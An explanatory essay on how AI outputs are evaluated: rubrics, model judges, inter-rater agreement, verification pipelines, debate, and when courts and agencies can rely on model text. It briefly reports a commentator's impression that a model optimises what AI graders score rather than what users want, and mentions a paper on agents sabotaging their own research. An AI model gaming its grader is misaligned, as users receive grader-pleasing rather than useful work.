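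Later ratings can still mislead when some mistakes are more serious than others. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a mild symptom and 20 of them have a serious illness. One model reassures everyone. A more cautious model sends 100 people to a doctor, including 18 of the 20 who are ill, and reassures the rest. Six months later, the developer asks all 1,000 people whether the advice was right. If everyone answers accurately, the first model gets 980 yeses and the cautious one gets only 916, because it sent 82 healthy people to the doctor unnecessarily. But the cautious model wrongly reassured only two seriously ill people, while the first model wrongly reassured all 20.

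The developer would therefore have to ask both whether there was a mistake and how much harm it did. It would also need answers from the people who were harmed, but someone who is seriously ill may be less likely than a healthy person to reply to a survey.

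## Grading by rubric, expert and model judge

An accountant can grade a tax opinion when its reader can't, but accountants are expensive. Developers therefore ask experts to list what a good answer contains, and then have a language model grade answers against that list. The list is called a *rubric*, and a language model that grades another model's output is called a *model judge*. Developers use rubrics and model judges for essays, business strategies, research proposals and legal analysis, where there is no program to run and often no later event that shows whether the answer was right.

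### From a rubric to a score

A lawyer might write this rubric for the landlord's opinion on whether a money order in the mail slot counts as "received":

| Criterion | Points | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the late-fee clause accurately | 2 | The lease |
| Notes that the lease doesn't define "received" | 3 | The lease |
| Cites only cases that exist | 3 | A legal database |
| Gives the tenant's strongest argument | 4 | Legal judgment |
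| Reaches the better-supported conclusion | 4 | Legal judgment |

The model judge usually gets the opinion and one criterion at a time. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a format in which the judge returns 1.0 if the text clearly satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it is borderline, 0.0 if it fails and "NA" if the criterion doesn't apply. A program can then multiply each score by the criterion's points and add up the results. An opinion that gets the documents right and the law wrong would score 8 out of 16.

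Rubrics for professional work are much longer. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks for junior investment bankers, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and presenting the result in slides. Each task takes a banker five hours on average. Experts wrote a rubric of 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Two practicing bankers separately graded AI agents' work on 24 of these tasks and agreed on 92.1 percent of the 2,464 criteria.

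Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two judges who each pass 90 percent of essays at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge passes things:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The bankers' kappa was 0.82. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports 85 percent agreement on whether research papers passed a screening question, but a kappa of 0.46. Most papers passed, so kappa's formula puts expected chance agreement at about 72 percent. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.79 on the same data, so readers need to know which statistic a study used.

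A model judge's agreement score also depends on which human verdicts it is compared with. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on recognizing physical dangers, two experts graded responses separately and then resolved their disagreements. The human agreement figure comes from their initial verdicts, but the model judges were compared with the final ones. The final verdicts probably contain fewer mistakes, which makes them easier for a good judge to match. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) is fairer because it compares both the models and the individual reviewers with a panel's combined verdict.

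In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. If the 0.59 compares Astra with one expert at a time, Astra did about as well as another expert would have. If it compares Astra with the experts' average, which is less noisy, Astra did somewhat worse than another expert would have.

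### Judging research proposals

Experts agree much less about research proposals than about spreadsheets. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

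Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their discussion pair 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give. After discussion, the rate was 49 percent. Where researchers reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 percent before discussion to 68 percent after it, but those figures are based on 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

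Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 28 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or it was unclear how fully it answered the prompt. In another 9 percent, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, accounted for 23 percent, and different views of what makes research valuable for 21 percent. Doing the research could resolve many of the factual disagreements, but people judge proposals to decide which research to do.

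For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. For this estimate, they often had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Using only researchers who had scored both gives 83 percent, but covers just 50 pairs. Both figures measure agreement on the clearest cases, not on research proposals in general.

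The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. The others all scored close enough to 50 percent that they might have been guessing, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points.

Fable got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score was 60 percent, so it must have got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that came from the same prompt, which is much worse than guessing. The likely reason is that models favored whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, although they were told not to focus on this. Hiding the prompt raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. So part of the gap between models and researchers comes from a tendency that developers may be able to correct,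 not from a lack of research judgment.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This seems right, since the schedule allowed about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it. Reviewers with a day to read the literature might agree more or favor different proposals.

### What agreement can and can't show

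Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it 87 percent of the time. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

This is the level of agreement that Baig and colleagues estimated. A perfect model would agree with a given researcher's labels only 87 percent of the time, because it would be marked wrong whenever the researcher made a mistake. A model that scored 95 percent would have to be copying the researcher's mistakes. Expert labels therefore put a ceiling on the score that even a perfect model can earn, and the more often the experts disagree, the lower this ceiling gets. (On the same assumptions, Fable's 60 percent would mean that it picks the better proposal about 64 percent of the time.)

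But the assumption that errors are independent may be false, because experts can agree for reasons other than quality. If the researchers all favor a fashionable method that turns out not to work, they could agree 77 percent of the time and be right no more often than chance. Two lawyers who had both overlooked California's rule on damages fixed in advance would have agreed that the late fee was enforceable.

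Expert verdicts can also depend heavily on the expert. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which patent applications would be granted. The examiner's approval rate on other applications predicted the outcome slightly better than a simple model based on the application's text. Examiners specialize, so some may approve more applications just because they receive better ones.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers rated AI-written research proposals and ideas from real papers, and the ideas from real papers scored higher on average. But one document, based on a 2026 paper about AI agents that sabotage their own research, scored lower overall than two AI-written proposals, and the reviewer guessed that an AI had written it. The low score could still be right, since published papers can be bad. We could find out only from the paper's later influence or from attempts to build on it.

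### What written criteria leave out

Even with perfect experts, a rubric contains only what they managed to put into words. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much gets lost. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had accepted, rewarded or voted on, from merged code and prize-winning papers to upvoted jokes. These gave 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they trained three predictors of which texts people would prefer:

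- The "verifiable" predictor used only features that a program can compute.
- The "articulable" predictor also used a model judge's scores on written criteria.
- The full predictor was a language model trained on the texts themselves, which could also use those scores.

They scored each predictor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the articulable predictor reached 0.665 and the full one 0.792, so programs and written criteria captured this share of what the full predictor learned:

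(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57 percent

Programs and criteria together captured at least 85 percent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85 percent in humor, fiction and peer review. Programs alone captured 13 to 80 percent, depending on the field. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the remainder may be "tacit" preference, meaning standards that people share but can't fully state, though they don't claim to have proved this. They tested several other explanations, including missing criteria, weak judges and accidental clues such as the time of posting, and none fully accounted for the remainder.

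The gap affects which text is chosen. When the articulable and full predictors chose different papers as the most cited, the full predictor was right 4.4 times as often. When they disagreed about which answer was accepted on a mathematics forum, it was right only 1.4 times as often.

The "verifiable" part of these results is much weaker than it sounds. After reviewers objected that a feature computed by code isn't necessarily verifiable, Spangher and colleagues audited the 940 features behind it. Only 17, all from a single coding task, were executable checks, which establish a definite property such as whether code passes its tests. Another 918 were statistics about the text, such as its length or readability, and the other five were metadata or scores from trained models. A program can measure an essay's average sentence length without error, but that measurement doesn't show whether the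 essay is good.

The researchers then built real checks wherever they could. For competition mathematics, they compared final answers with an answer key. They could do this for 46 percent of the solutions, and it did not improve the prediction, perhaps because correct solutions already read differently from wrong ones. The study predicts which solutions people choose, and people can choose a clear explanation over an equally correct but less clear one, so the result doesn't show that mathematics is hard to verify.

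Adding criteria may not help much, because someone still has to apply them. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but writing more rules did not. Evidence that rubrics improve model judges can also be thin. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), people sided with a rubric-based judge on 63 percent of the pairs where it disagreed with a baseline judge, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

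When a developer trains a model on rubric scores, anything missing from the rubric is also missing from the reward. Spangher and colleagues looked for signs of this by having both predictors rank the same AI-written and human responses. The full predictor's top-ranked response placed around the 70th percentile in the articulable predictor's ranking, while the articulable predictor's top-ranked response placed around the 60th in the full predictor's. The difference is modest, and the researchers didn't train a model on either predictor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but you would expect it from training against model judges.

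### Letting the judge open the files

Some grading errors come from limits on what the judge is allowed to see. If an agent types a company's value into a spreadsheet instead of calculating it with a formula, the text of the cell looks the same. The difference appears when someone changes an assumption and the value doesn't update.

Dücker and colleagues compared four systems for judging the bankers' tasks. AutoRubric reads the record of the agent's steps, including the commands it ran and their results, but can't open the finished files. Archipelago reads text extracted from the files. Agent-as-a-Judge finds and reads the files in a planned sequence of steps. Gandalf, an agent the researchers built, opens a copy of the files in their original formats, runs code on them and chooses what to inspect next. It can't alter the work it grades.

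The agents' work met about two-thirds of the criteria, so a judge could look fairly accurate by always answering "met". Dücker and colleagues therefore scored how well each judge found unmet criteria:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that were correct, and R is the share of unmet criteria that the judge found. With an inexpensive model, Gandalf scored 0.864, against 0.852 for the next-best judge, which cost five times as much to run. When the judges used GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf led by more than 0.12.

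Opening the files helped more on some tasks than on others. AutoRubric, which uses only the record of steps, was well behind Gandalf on the banking work but came close on a set of personal-productivity tasks, where Gandalf scored 0.955 and the best rival 0.934. A plausible reason is that the record shows whether an agent sent an email, but not whether a spreadsheet's formulas work. Gandalf was also given written guidance on banking conventions, so access to the files may not explain its whole lead.

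### Splitting off the facts

The bankers agreed so often partly because their rubrics broke the work into small factual questions. Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria by the main kind of check each needs. About 21 percent involve recalculating a figure, 16 percent comparing a number with its source, and 13 percent confirming that required parts are present. Only about 5 percent concern disclosures and the strategic story.

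A developer can treat a legal opinion the same way, by listing its quotations, dates, calculations and citations and checking each against a document. These checks are worth doing because many bad answers fail them. On the financial analysis tasks in *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), unsupported facts or inferences appeared in 85.9 percent of failed answers.

Someone still has to decide which claims matter and how much each should count. An opinion can quote the lease accurately, cite only real cases and still reach the wrong conclusion. Rubric writers may also be tempted to give most of the points to whatever is easiest to check. Half the points in the landlord's rubric are for matters a paralegal could look up, though the landlord mainly wants to know who is right about the money order.

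### Reproducing an analysis independently

Chen and colleagues' system, VADE, builds tasks from public documents such as company filings, and tests each reference answer before using it to grade anyone. The process has four main steps:

1. An AI agent writes an analysis with quotations and calculations. Ordinary code confirms that every quotation appears in the source and that the arithmetic is right.
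2. A second agent gets the question and the quoted evidence, but not the conclusions, and works out the answer itself.
3. A third agent compares the two analyses and reopens the sources to look for errors that both might share, because, as the paper puts it, "agreement is not proof".
4. If the analyses differ, the system repairs the task or has the second agent's work redone. Only when they match does it write the final question and a list of items that a correct answer must contain.

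One task concerns the bank SouthState, whose reserve for bad loans rose 33 percent in six months. Total lending grew 39 percent over the same period, so the reserve fell from 1.37 to 1.31 percent of loans. The reference answer is that the increase in the reserve doesn't show that the loans got riskier.

Independent reproduction found defects in 5.9 percent of the candidate finance tasks and 16.2 percent of the candidate law tasks. Two reviewers with finance backgrounds then examined 186 finished finance tasks and found that 93.5 percent needed no substantive revision. Nine of the 12 confirmed problems concerned unfair scoring, so writing the rubric seems to have been harder than getting the answer right.

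The reproduction is not fully independent. The agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kohli found that models tend to share mistakes even across companies. The second agent also works from evidence that others selected. If they left out a footnote that reverses the conclusion, the second agent may reproduce the error, and the system depends on its other reviews to catch it.

VADE also discards any candidate whose sources don't support a unique answer. That makes sense for building tests, but it removes the most contested questions, probably including the one about the money order. The remaining tasks still require judgment to choose the relevant evidence and decide which alternative answers to accept, and so does some of the grading. Two model judges rule on each item in an answer, and a third settles their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96.7 percent of the rulings on 60 answers.

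### Compiling judgments into small programs

Another approach derives the grading rules from labeled examples. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave a language model outputs labeled right or wrong and had it write short Python functions to tell them apart. The model then revised the functions based on the outputs they wrongly accepted or rejected. After 20 rounds, the system kept the set of functions that best matched the labels, with a preference for smaller sets. The final sets had between one and six functions.

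This often worked much better than the model's first attempt. On tasks that required calling software functions correctly, the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100. These scores appear to come from the same labeled examples that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the method works. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the checks to another model's answers, many still worked, but GPT-5.4's function-calling checks scored only 49.7, no better than its first attempt did on the same answers.

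The resulting checks take little compute to run, and anyone can read them, which is an advantage over a model judge. But a language model still has to extract their inputs, such as the final answer or the steps of an argument, and it can extract the wrong thing. The tests also covered mathematics, coding, function calls and following instructions, where existing graders could supply the labels. For legal opinions, experts would have to supply them, and the programs would reproduce the experts' mistakes. Judging by Spangher and colleagues' audit, many of those programs might measure length and layout.

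### Having models argue before a judge

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a person or another model decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack. One model might argue that the mail slot counts as part of the office, and its opponent could point to a paragraph of the lease that requires staff to sign for payments. The judge then needs to read only that paragraph.

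A theoretical argument for this uses the same kind of efficient checking that defines NP. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do polynomial-time checks could correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. This works because the debaters keep narrowing their dispute until the judge needs to check only one small step of a huge argument. But real debaters aren't perfect, and a dispute over "received" may never narrow to a step that anyone can check.

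Studies with human participants have had mixed results. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but the safety researchers who discussed proposals in pairs didn't agree more with their colleagues overall afterward. Neither study tested a full debate, in which each side can answer the other.

A debate can expose an invented case or a missed paragraph. If both models describe the lease and the cases accurately and still disagree, the judge has to decide which argument is stronger, and may choose the more eloquent one. Debate also fails when both models rely on the same false premise, since neither is likely to challenge it.

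## Instrumental and authoritative uses

An AI-written program that calculates late fees is equally checkable whether or not the landlord tests it. A landlord who tests it is relying on what the program does (instrumental use), while one who sends out its bills without reading them is relying on the AI that wrote it (authoritative use).

You can usually tell these uses apart by imagining that the same output came from a different source. If a stranger had written the program and it gave the right fee in every case, the landlord could use it just as well. But a stranger's note saying "the clause permits the fee" would give the landlord no reason to charge anyone.

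Most real use falls between instrumental and authoritative, because few checks are perfect. When a check is imperfect, the chance that a passing program is right depends partly on how often the model is right. A landlord who runs such a check and then trusts the program is therefore still relying partly on the model, and more so when the check is weaker.

### The four combinations

| | Instrumental use | Authoritative use |
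|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | The landlord compares the program's fees with hand-calculated ones before billing anyone | The landlord sends out the program's bills unread |
| Hard to check | The landlord asks for arguments about the word "received", to find out what the tenant might say | The landlord charges the tenant because the model's opinion was that the clause permits it |

Authoritative use of an output that is easy to check is the simplest problem to fix, because someone only has to check it. A mild example is *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case about a woman who left her dog in a car on a hot day. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe how Judge Joshua Deahl, in dissent, asked ChatGPT whether 80 minutes in a car at 98 degrees, with the windows down a few inches, would harm a dog, and got an unequivocal yes. Deahl used this as some evidence that the danger is common knowledge, while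 warning that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for that. A survey could test whether people know about the danger, and a vet with a thermometer could test whether it is real.

Even if nobody can tell whether the opinion on "received" is right, its effects can show whether it worked as an instrument, because the landlord relies on it for something other than a correct answer. A list of arguments, for example, has worked if it includes a point the landlord had missed, and the landlord can recognize that without knowing who is right about the lease. Grimmelmann and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin to find out which result you are hoping for. The coin doesn't have to be fair, because the useful information is your reaction.

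Two people can also use the same output differently. In 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss, a British appeal judge, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and had put the summary in a judgment. *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) quotes him explaining that he already knew the answer and had been about to write a similar paragraph himself, so he could check the summary against his own knowledge. A judge new to the subject who pasted in the same paragraph would have been using ChatGPT as an authority.

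### Proofs, programs and court opinions

*Generative Misinterpretation* draws a related distinction, though it doesn't pair the terms "instrumental" and "authoritative". Grimmelmann and colleagues write that language models are already good at tasks such as writing JavaScript code, where the text is "valued for what it does." People value a court's opinion partly for the process behind it, and they expect the judge to have considered the sources in good faith and reasoned from them to a conclusion.

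A correct mathematical proof remains correct even if the mathematician who published it later says that it came in a divine message. Srinivasa Ramanujan, for instance, credited a goddess with inspiring his mathematical work. But suppose a judge publishes a well-argued opinion and later reveals that a divine message had commanded the result. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that this would undermine the judge's claim to have engaged in legal reasoning, even though the text of the opinion is unchanged.

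A reader can check the steps of a proof without knowing where they came from, so mathematicians can accept a proof from a model that guesses, as long as Lean verifies it and the statement proved is the right one. A reader can also check some of a legal opinion this way, such as its quotations, but not whether the judge decided in good faith.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also imagine a dog that predicts court rulings with uncanny accuracy by choosing between labeled food bowls. They say that nobody would let it decide cases, which seems right. A company facing a lawsuit would still be wise to consult the dog before deciding whether to settle, because later rulings would show whether its predictions were good.

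The value of other outputs also depends on how they are produced. People accept a jury's verdict because 12 jurors heard the evidence and deliberated, even though a coin toss could produce the same verdict with less effort. *Generative Misinterpretation* has three authors, at least two of whom have replaced take-home exams with supervised ones because a good essay written at home no longer shows that the student understood the course. *The text is not the product* (Herzog, 2026) similarly distinguishes academic texts that are products from those that are a means to something else.

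If people value the process only because careful reasoning tends to produce right answers, a model with a good enough record could replace it. But no record would be enough if they think a person is owed a decision by other people who have considered the case. Avery calls this the "hard" problem because it would remain even if AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. He notes that people are content to judge surgery or algorithmic trading by the result, whether a human or a machine did the work.

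Grimmelmann and colleagues make a narrower argument. They say readers have long treated a well-reasoned opinion as evidence that a judge did the reasoning. This inference was never perfect, but it worked fairly well when such opinions were hard to write any other way. Now a model can write a persuasive opinion for either side in seconds. Grimmelmann and colleagues take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties, and they allow that models might one day be fit to judge.

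Some human judges also choose the result first and find the reasons afterward, which is a reason to distrust those judges rather than to trust the model.

### The case for consulting a model

The best-known judicial experiments with language models were more modest than this debate might suggest. One arose from *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, in which an insurer had refused to defend a landscaper against a lawsuit accusing him of negligently installing a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard. His policy covered landscaping, but the main opinion (Branch, 2024) resolved the case without deciding whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping.

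In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described having a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered that it can. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, Newsom argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on an enormous amount of text from the internet. He added that judges rarely explain their choice of dictionary, but they can publish their questions to a model and its full answers. A summary from the ATO, Australia's tax office, stresses that Newsom proposed models only as possible "additional datapoints".

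Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, in which he and Rosenbaum (2024) each wrote a separate opinion. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. The sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked three models what it meant, ten times each.

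The 30 answers differed in wording, but all described restraint by something tangible, such as another person's grip or a pair of handcuffs. This matched the result Rosenbaum got by looking up the words separately and combining the definitions. The variation worried Newsom at first, but he came to see it as a good sign, because ordinary people would also give slightly different answers with a common core. He concluded that models could play a "valuable auxiliary role" beside dictionaries and other tools, but denied that they could provide scientific certainty. The models' answers didn't decide this case either, because earlier rulings required the court to uphold the longer sentence.

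The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make a fuller case for using models to interpret contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which Newsom cites. They accept that nobody can really know what the parties intended, so a court has to make its best guess. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, Arbel and Hoffman present models as tools for courts with limited resources, not as robot judges. They consider the method "good enough for many cases" in which courts now use costlier methods that may be no more certain. This is a serious argument, because a landlord and a tenant arguing over a $120 fee can't afford a survey of how English speakers use the word "received".

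### The reliability gap

Grimmelmann and colleagues identify two gaps that this kind of interpretation would have to close. The reliability gap concerns whether the method gives consistent results when irrelevant details change. The epistemic gap concerns whether it measures what its users think it measures.

They tested reliability by repeating some of Arbel and Hoffman's examples, which they chose because the two professors had documented their methods unusually well. One involved a couple, the Famiglios, whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

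Arbel and Hoffman gave an OpenAI model the agreement and asked which date applied. They looked at the probabilities it assigned to the missing word in "The ___ filing would determine the number of full years of marriage." The model gave "second" a probability of 94.72 percent and "first" 0.68 percent. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time of the replication, so Grimmelmann and colleagues used a later version. It gave "first" a probability of 54.16 percent, more than twice that of "second."

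The later model's answers were also inconsistent. If an answer began with "the", the model was twice as likely to continue with "first filing" as with "second filing", but if it began with "the date of the", "second" was five times as likely as "first". When the researchers made the question multiple-choice, the model almost always picked option A, whichever filing that was.

Answers to the trampoline question were just as sensitive to wording. Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 a thousand times, and the model answered yes about twice as often as no. When they replaced his opening question with "whats landscaping mean?", it answered no six times as often as yes.

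These are old models, and newer ones may be much more consistent. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 models seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, although swapping the spouses' names, Jennie and Mark, affected how readily the models gave a definite answer.

Courts aren't always consistent either. Rosenbaum counts at least five federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun to find that someone was "physically restrained", and five, including her own, that don't. If inconsistency alone ruled out a method, it would rule out judges too. But a higher court can settle a disagreement between courts, and nobody had a procedure for deciding which of the two OpenAI models was right about the Famiglios.

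### The epistemic gap

Better consistency wouldn't close the epistemic gap. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare the problem to estimating the temperature of the sun's surface by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. A large enough survey would give a very stable average, but that average would measure the buyers' beliefs rather than the sun's temperature.

Their objection to Newsom's 30 answers is similar. He wrote that consistent answers would make it more likely that a model was giving the "correct" response. That follows only if there is already some reason to think the model's answers track what the phrase means. Thirty answers from three models also provide much less evidence than thirty independent answers would, because models tend to share mistakes, as Kohli found.

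In both cases the models' answers matched Newsom's impression, and Grimmelmann and colleagues wonder what he would have done if they hadn't. Newsom said he was wary of accepting an answer just because it fit his expectations, but asking more models doesn't remove that risk if he would have looked harder for faults in an answer he disliked.

Testing can close part of the epistemic gap, because how people use a phrase is a matter of fact. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked 2,800 English speakers about the meaning of words in statutes. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared ChatGPT's answers with that survey and found significant differences for three of the four ways they questioned the model.

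Tobia also found that dictionaries and searches of large text collections tracked the public's answers less well than judges who used neither, so this isn't a reason for judges to go back to dictionaries. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that models could turn out to beat both dictionaries and text searches. But even a model that predicted such surveys perfectly would show only how people use the word. Someone would still have to decide whether ordinary usage should settle the case, which is a disputed question about law that no survey can answer.

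### Whether matching past rulings counts as feedback

The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky proposes a simpler test, which is to download a few hundred briefs from the federal courts' records system, have a model decide the cases, and compare its decisions with the real ones. In an informal trial he ran, Claude decided 27 of 37 Supreme Court cases (73 percent) the way the justices had. But the Supreme Court reverses roughly 70 percent of the decisions it reviews, so a program that always predicted reversal would probably have done about as well.

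A court's ruling is external feedback because it comes from the judges and not from the model. It is the ground truth for a prediction of how the court will rule. On the question of what the law means, however, the ruling is another authority's answer and may be wrong.

*Deleon* shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Newsom and Rosenbaum both accepted the longer sentence because their court's earlier rulings required it, but both wrote that those rulings were mistaken. Suppose somebody tests a model by asking whether the cashier was physically restrained. For the same robbery and the same guideline, the right answer is yes if the answer key comes from the federal appeals court in Atlanta and no if it comes from the one in New York.

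Still, a job sometimes requires agreeing with an authority. A trial judge in Alabama has to follow the appeals court in Atlanta, whether or not that court reads the guideline well. A model that reliably matches the court's rulings gives such a judge the right answer for the job. Matching past rulings is therefore a reasonable test for routine cases under settled precedent.

Agreement with the courts is a much weaker test for new questions, and a high overall score can hide this. Suppose a model decides 900 routine appeals as the courts did but does no better than chance on 100 contested ones. It will still match the courts about 95 percent of the time. Judges with contested cases would probably be the most tempted to consult it.

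In the ten mismatches, Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Supreme Court's. He may be right, but as Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, the Court's decisions then no longer serve as ground truth, and readers have to trust Unikowsky's legal judgment instead. If matches count in favor of the model and mismatches count against the Court, no result can count against the model.

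### How an AI text can earn weight

Grimmelmann and colleagues do not oppose lawyers or judges using language models, and they describe three ways an AI-written text can legitimately carry weight in the legal process.

A model's text may be useful simply as rhetoric. A lawyer can ask for persuasive arguments for a client and then confirm that the cited cases exist, since courts have punished lawyers for citing invented ones. A judge can ask for objections to a draft opinion and use them to improve it. Neither has to believe the model, because they can evaluate each argument themselves.

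Another way is experimental validation. Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest a tool that looks for common but invalid clauses in rental agreements from a particular place. Developers could test it on agreements that experts have labeled, and keep retesting it to make sure it stays accurate. A housing court might then use it to decide which cases need attention first. This is authoritative use because nobody would recheck each flag, but the authority comes from tests on similar documents, not from how convincing the output sounds. Experimental validation works only for tasks with right answers to test against, so it couldn't validate an opinion on the money order.

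The third way is adversarial testing, in which one side offers a model's output as evidence and the other side tries to discredit it. Courts already handle trademark surveys this way. Over a thousand such surveys appeared in reported cases between 1991 and 2012, and opposing lawyers often attack the wording of the questions. With a model, they might ask why the expert chose Claude over ChatGPT, or why the prompt used "plaintiff" and "defendant" instead of the parties' names. The Famiglio results suggest that such details could change the answer.

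A judge who consults a model alone faces no such challenge. Newsom reduced this problem by publishing his questions and the answers, which let Grimmelmann and colleagues rerun the questions, but only after the ruling, too late to help either party. Adversarial testing also requires an opponent who can afford it. A tenant disputing a $120 fee probably can't hire an expert to attack the other side's prompts, as a company can.

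### A benefits program with a disputed rule inside

Some uses are hard to classify because they combine both kinds of reliance. Suppose a state pays a housing benefit to households below a certain income, and the law doesn't specify whether a lodger belongs to the household. An agency has a model write the program that calculates payments, and the model writes it to count a lodger's income. The agency's testers assume the same reading, so every test passes. Payments arrive on time and in the calculated amounts, but 300 families with lodgers get nothing.

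The agency uses the program instrumentally as a calculator, since wrong sums would show up in the tests. It also uses the program authoritatively as an interpreter of the law, perhaps without noticing. A payment that arrives on time shows that the software works, but not that the agency read the law correctly.

The agency could separate these roles by making the lodger rule a setting in the program and running every application both ways. If a family's payment changes between the two runs, its benefit depends on the disputed reading. An official, or eventually a court, would then have to decide the question openly, while the agency could pay everyone else without waiting. This only works if somebody notices that the law is ambiguous.

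Unikowsky's proposal for veterans' benefits has a similar difficulty. He suggests giving a model the relevant part of the benefits manual and the veteran's evidence, then having it apply the law to the facts. If the model isn't generous enough, officials can adjust the prompt until the share of veterans who get benefits is satisfactory. That share is external feedback, but it measures generosity, not accuracy. If 600 of 1,000 veterans are entitled to benefits, a model could approve 600 people and still get 300 cases wrong, by refusing 150 who qualify and approving 150 who don't.

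Unikowsky also suggests that veterans could appeal to a human judge. This is a better safeguard because someone would look at the individual case, but it would catch only the errors that people appeal. The 150 veterans who got money by mistake have no reason to appeal, and some of the 150 who lost out may assume the model was right.

### A diagnosis that a biopsy confirms

A model examines 1,000 photographs of moles and flags 100 as possible skin cancer. A doctor biopsies those 100 moles, and a pathologist finds cancer in 40. For these 100 patients, the doctor is using the model instrumentally, to decide where to look. The diagnosis is based on the tissue, so it would be just as sound if a patient's spouse had noticed the mole instead.

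Even after the biopsy, the patient relies partly on authority, because they can't read the slide and have to trust the pathologist. Pathologists also sometimes disagree about borderline moles. But the pathologist's verdict is independent of the model's, and another pathologist can examine the same tissue.

The doctor sends the other 900 patients home because the model didn't flag them, so their diagnosis rests on the model's output alone, at least for now. If five of them have cancer, the clinic may not find out until the disease has spread. The doctor is therefore using the model instrumentally when it flags a mole and authoritatively when it doesn't. If the clinic advertised its diagnoses as "biopsy-confirmed", that would be true of the 40 cancers but wouldn't cover the patients it sent home. To find out how often the model misses cancer, the clinic would need to have a specialist examine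 a random sample of the unflagged patients, or follow them up later.

### When counterarguments become a verdict

Instrumental use can also turn into authoritative use unintentionally. Suppose the landlord asks for the best arguments on both sides about the money order, planning only to prepare for a dispute. The landlord might find the argument that the mail slot counts as receipt much more convincing and drop the fee, or find the opposing argument more convincing and charge it. Either way, the landlord has used the output to decide the question rather than just to prepare for the dispute.

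Grimmelmann and colleagues warn lawyers and judges that a model's more persuasive argument for one side isn't evidence that the strongest case for that side beats the strongest case for the other. The model may argue one side better for arbitrary reasons, and its arguments aren't necessarily the strongest available.

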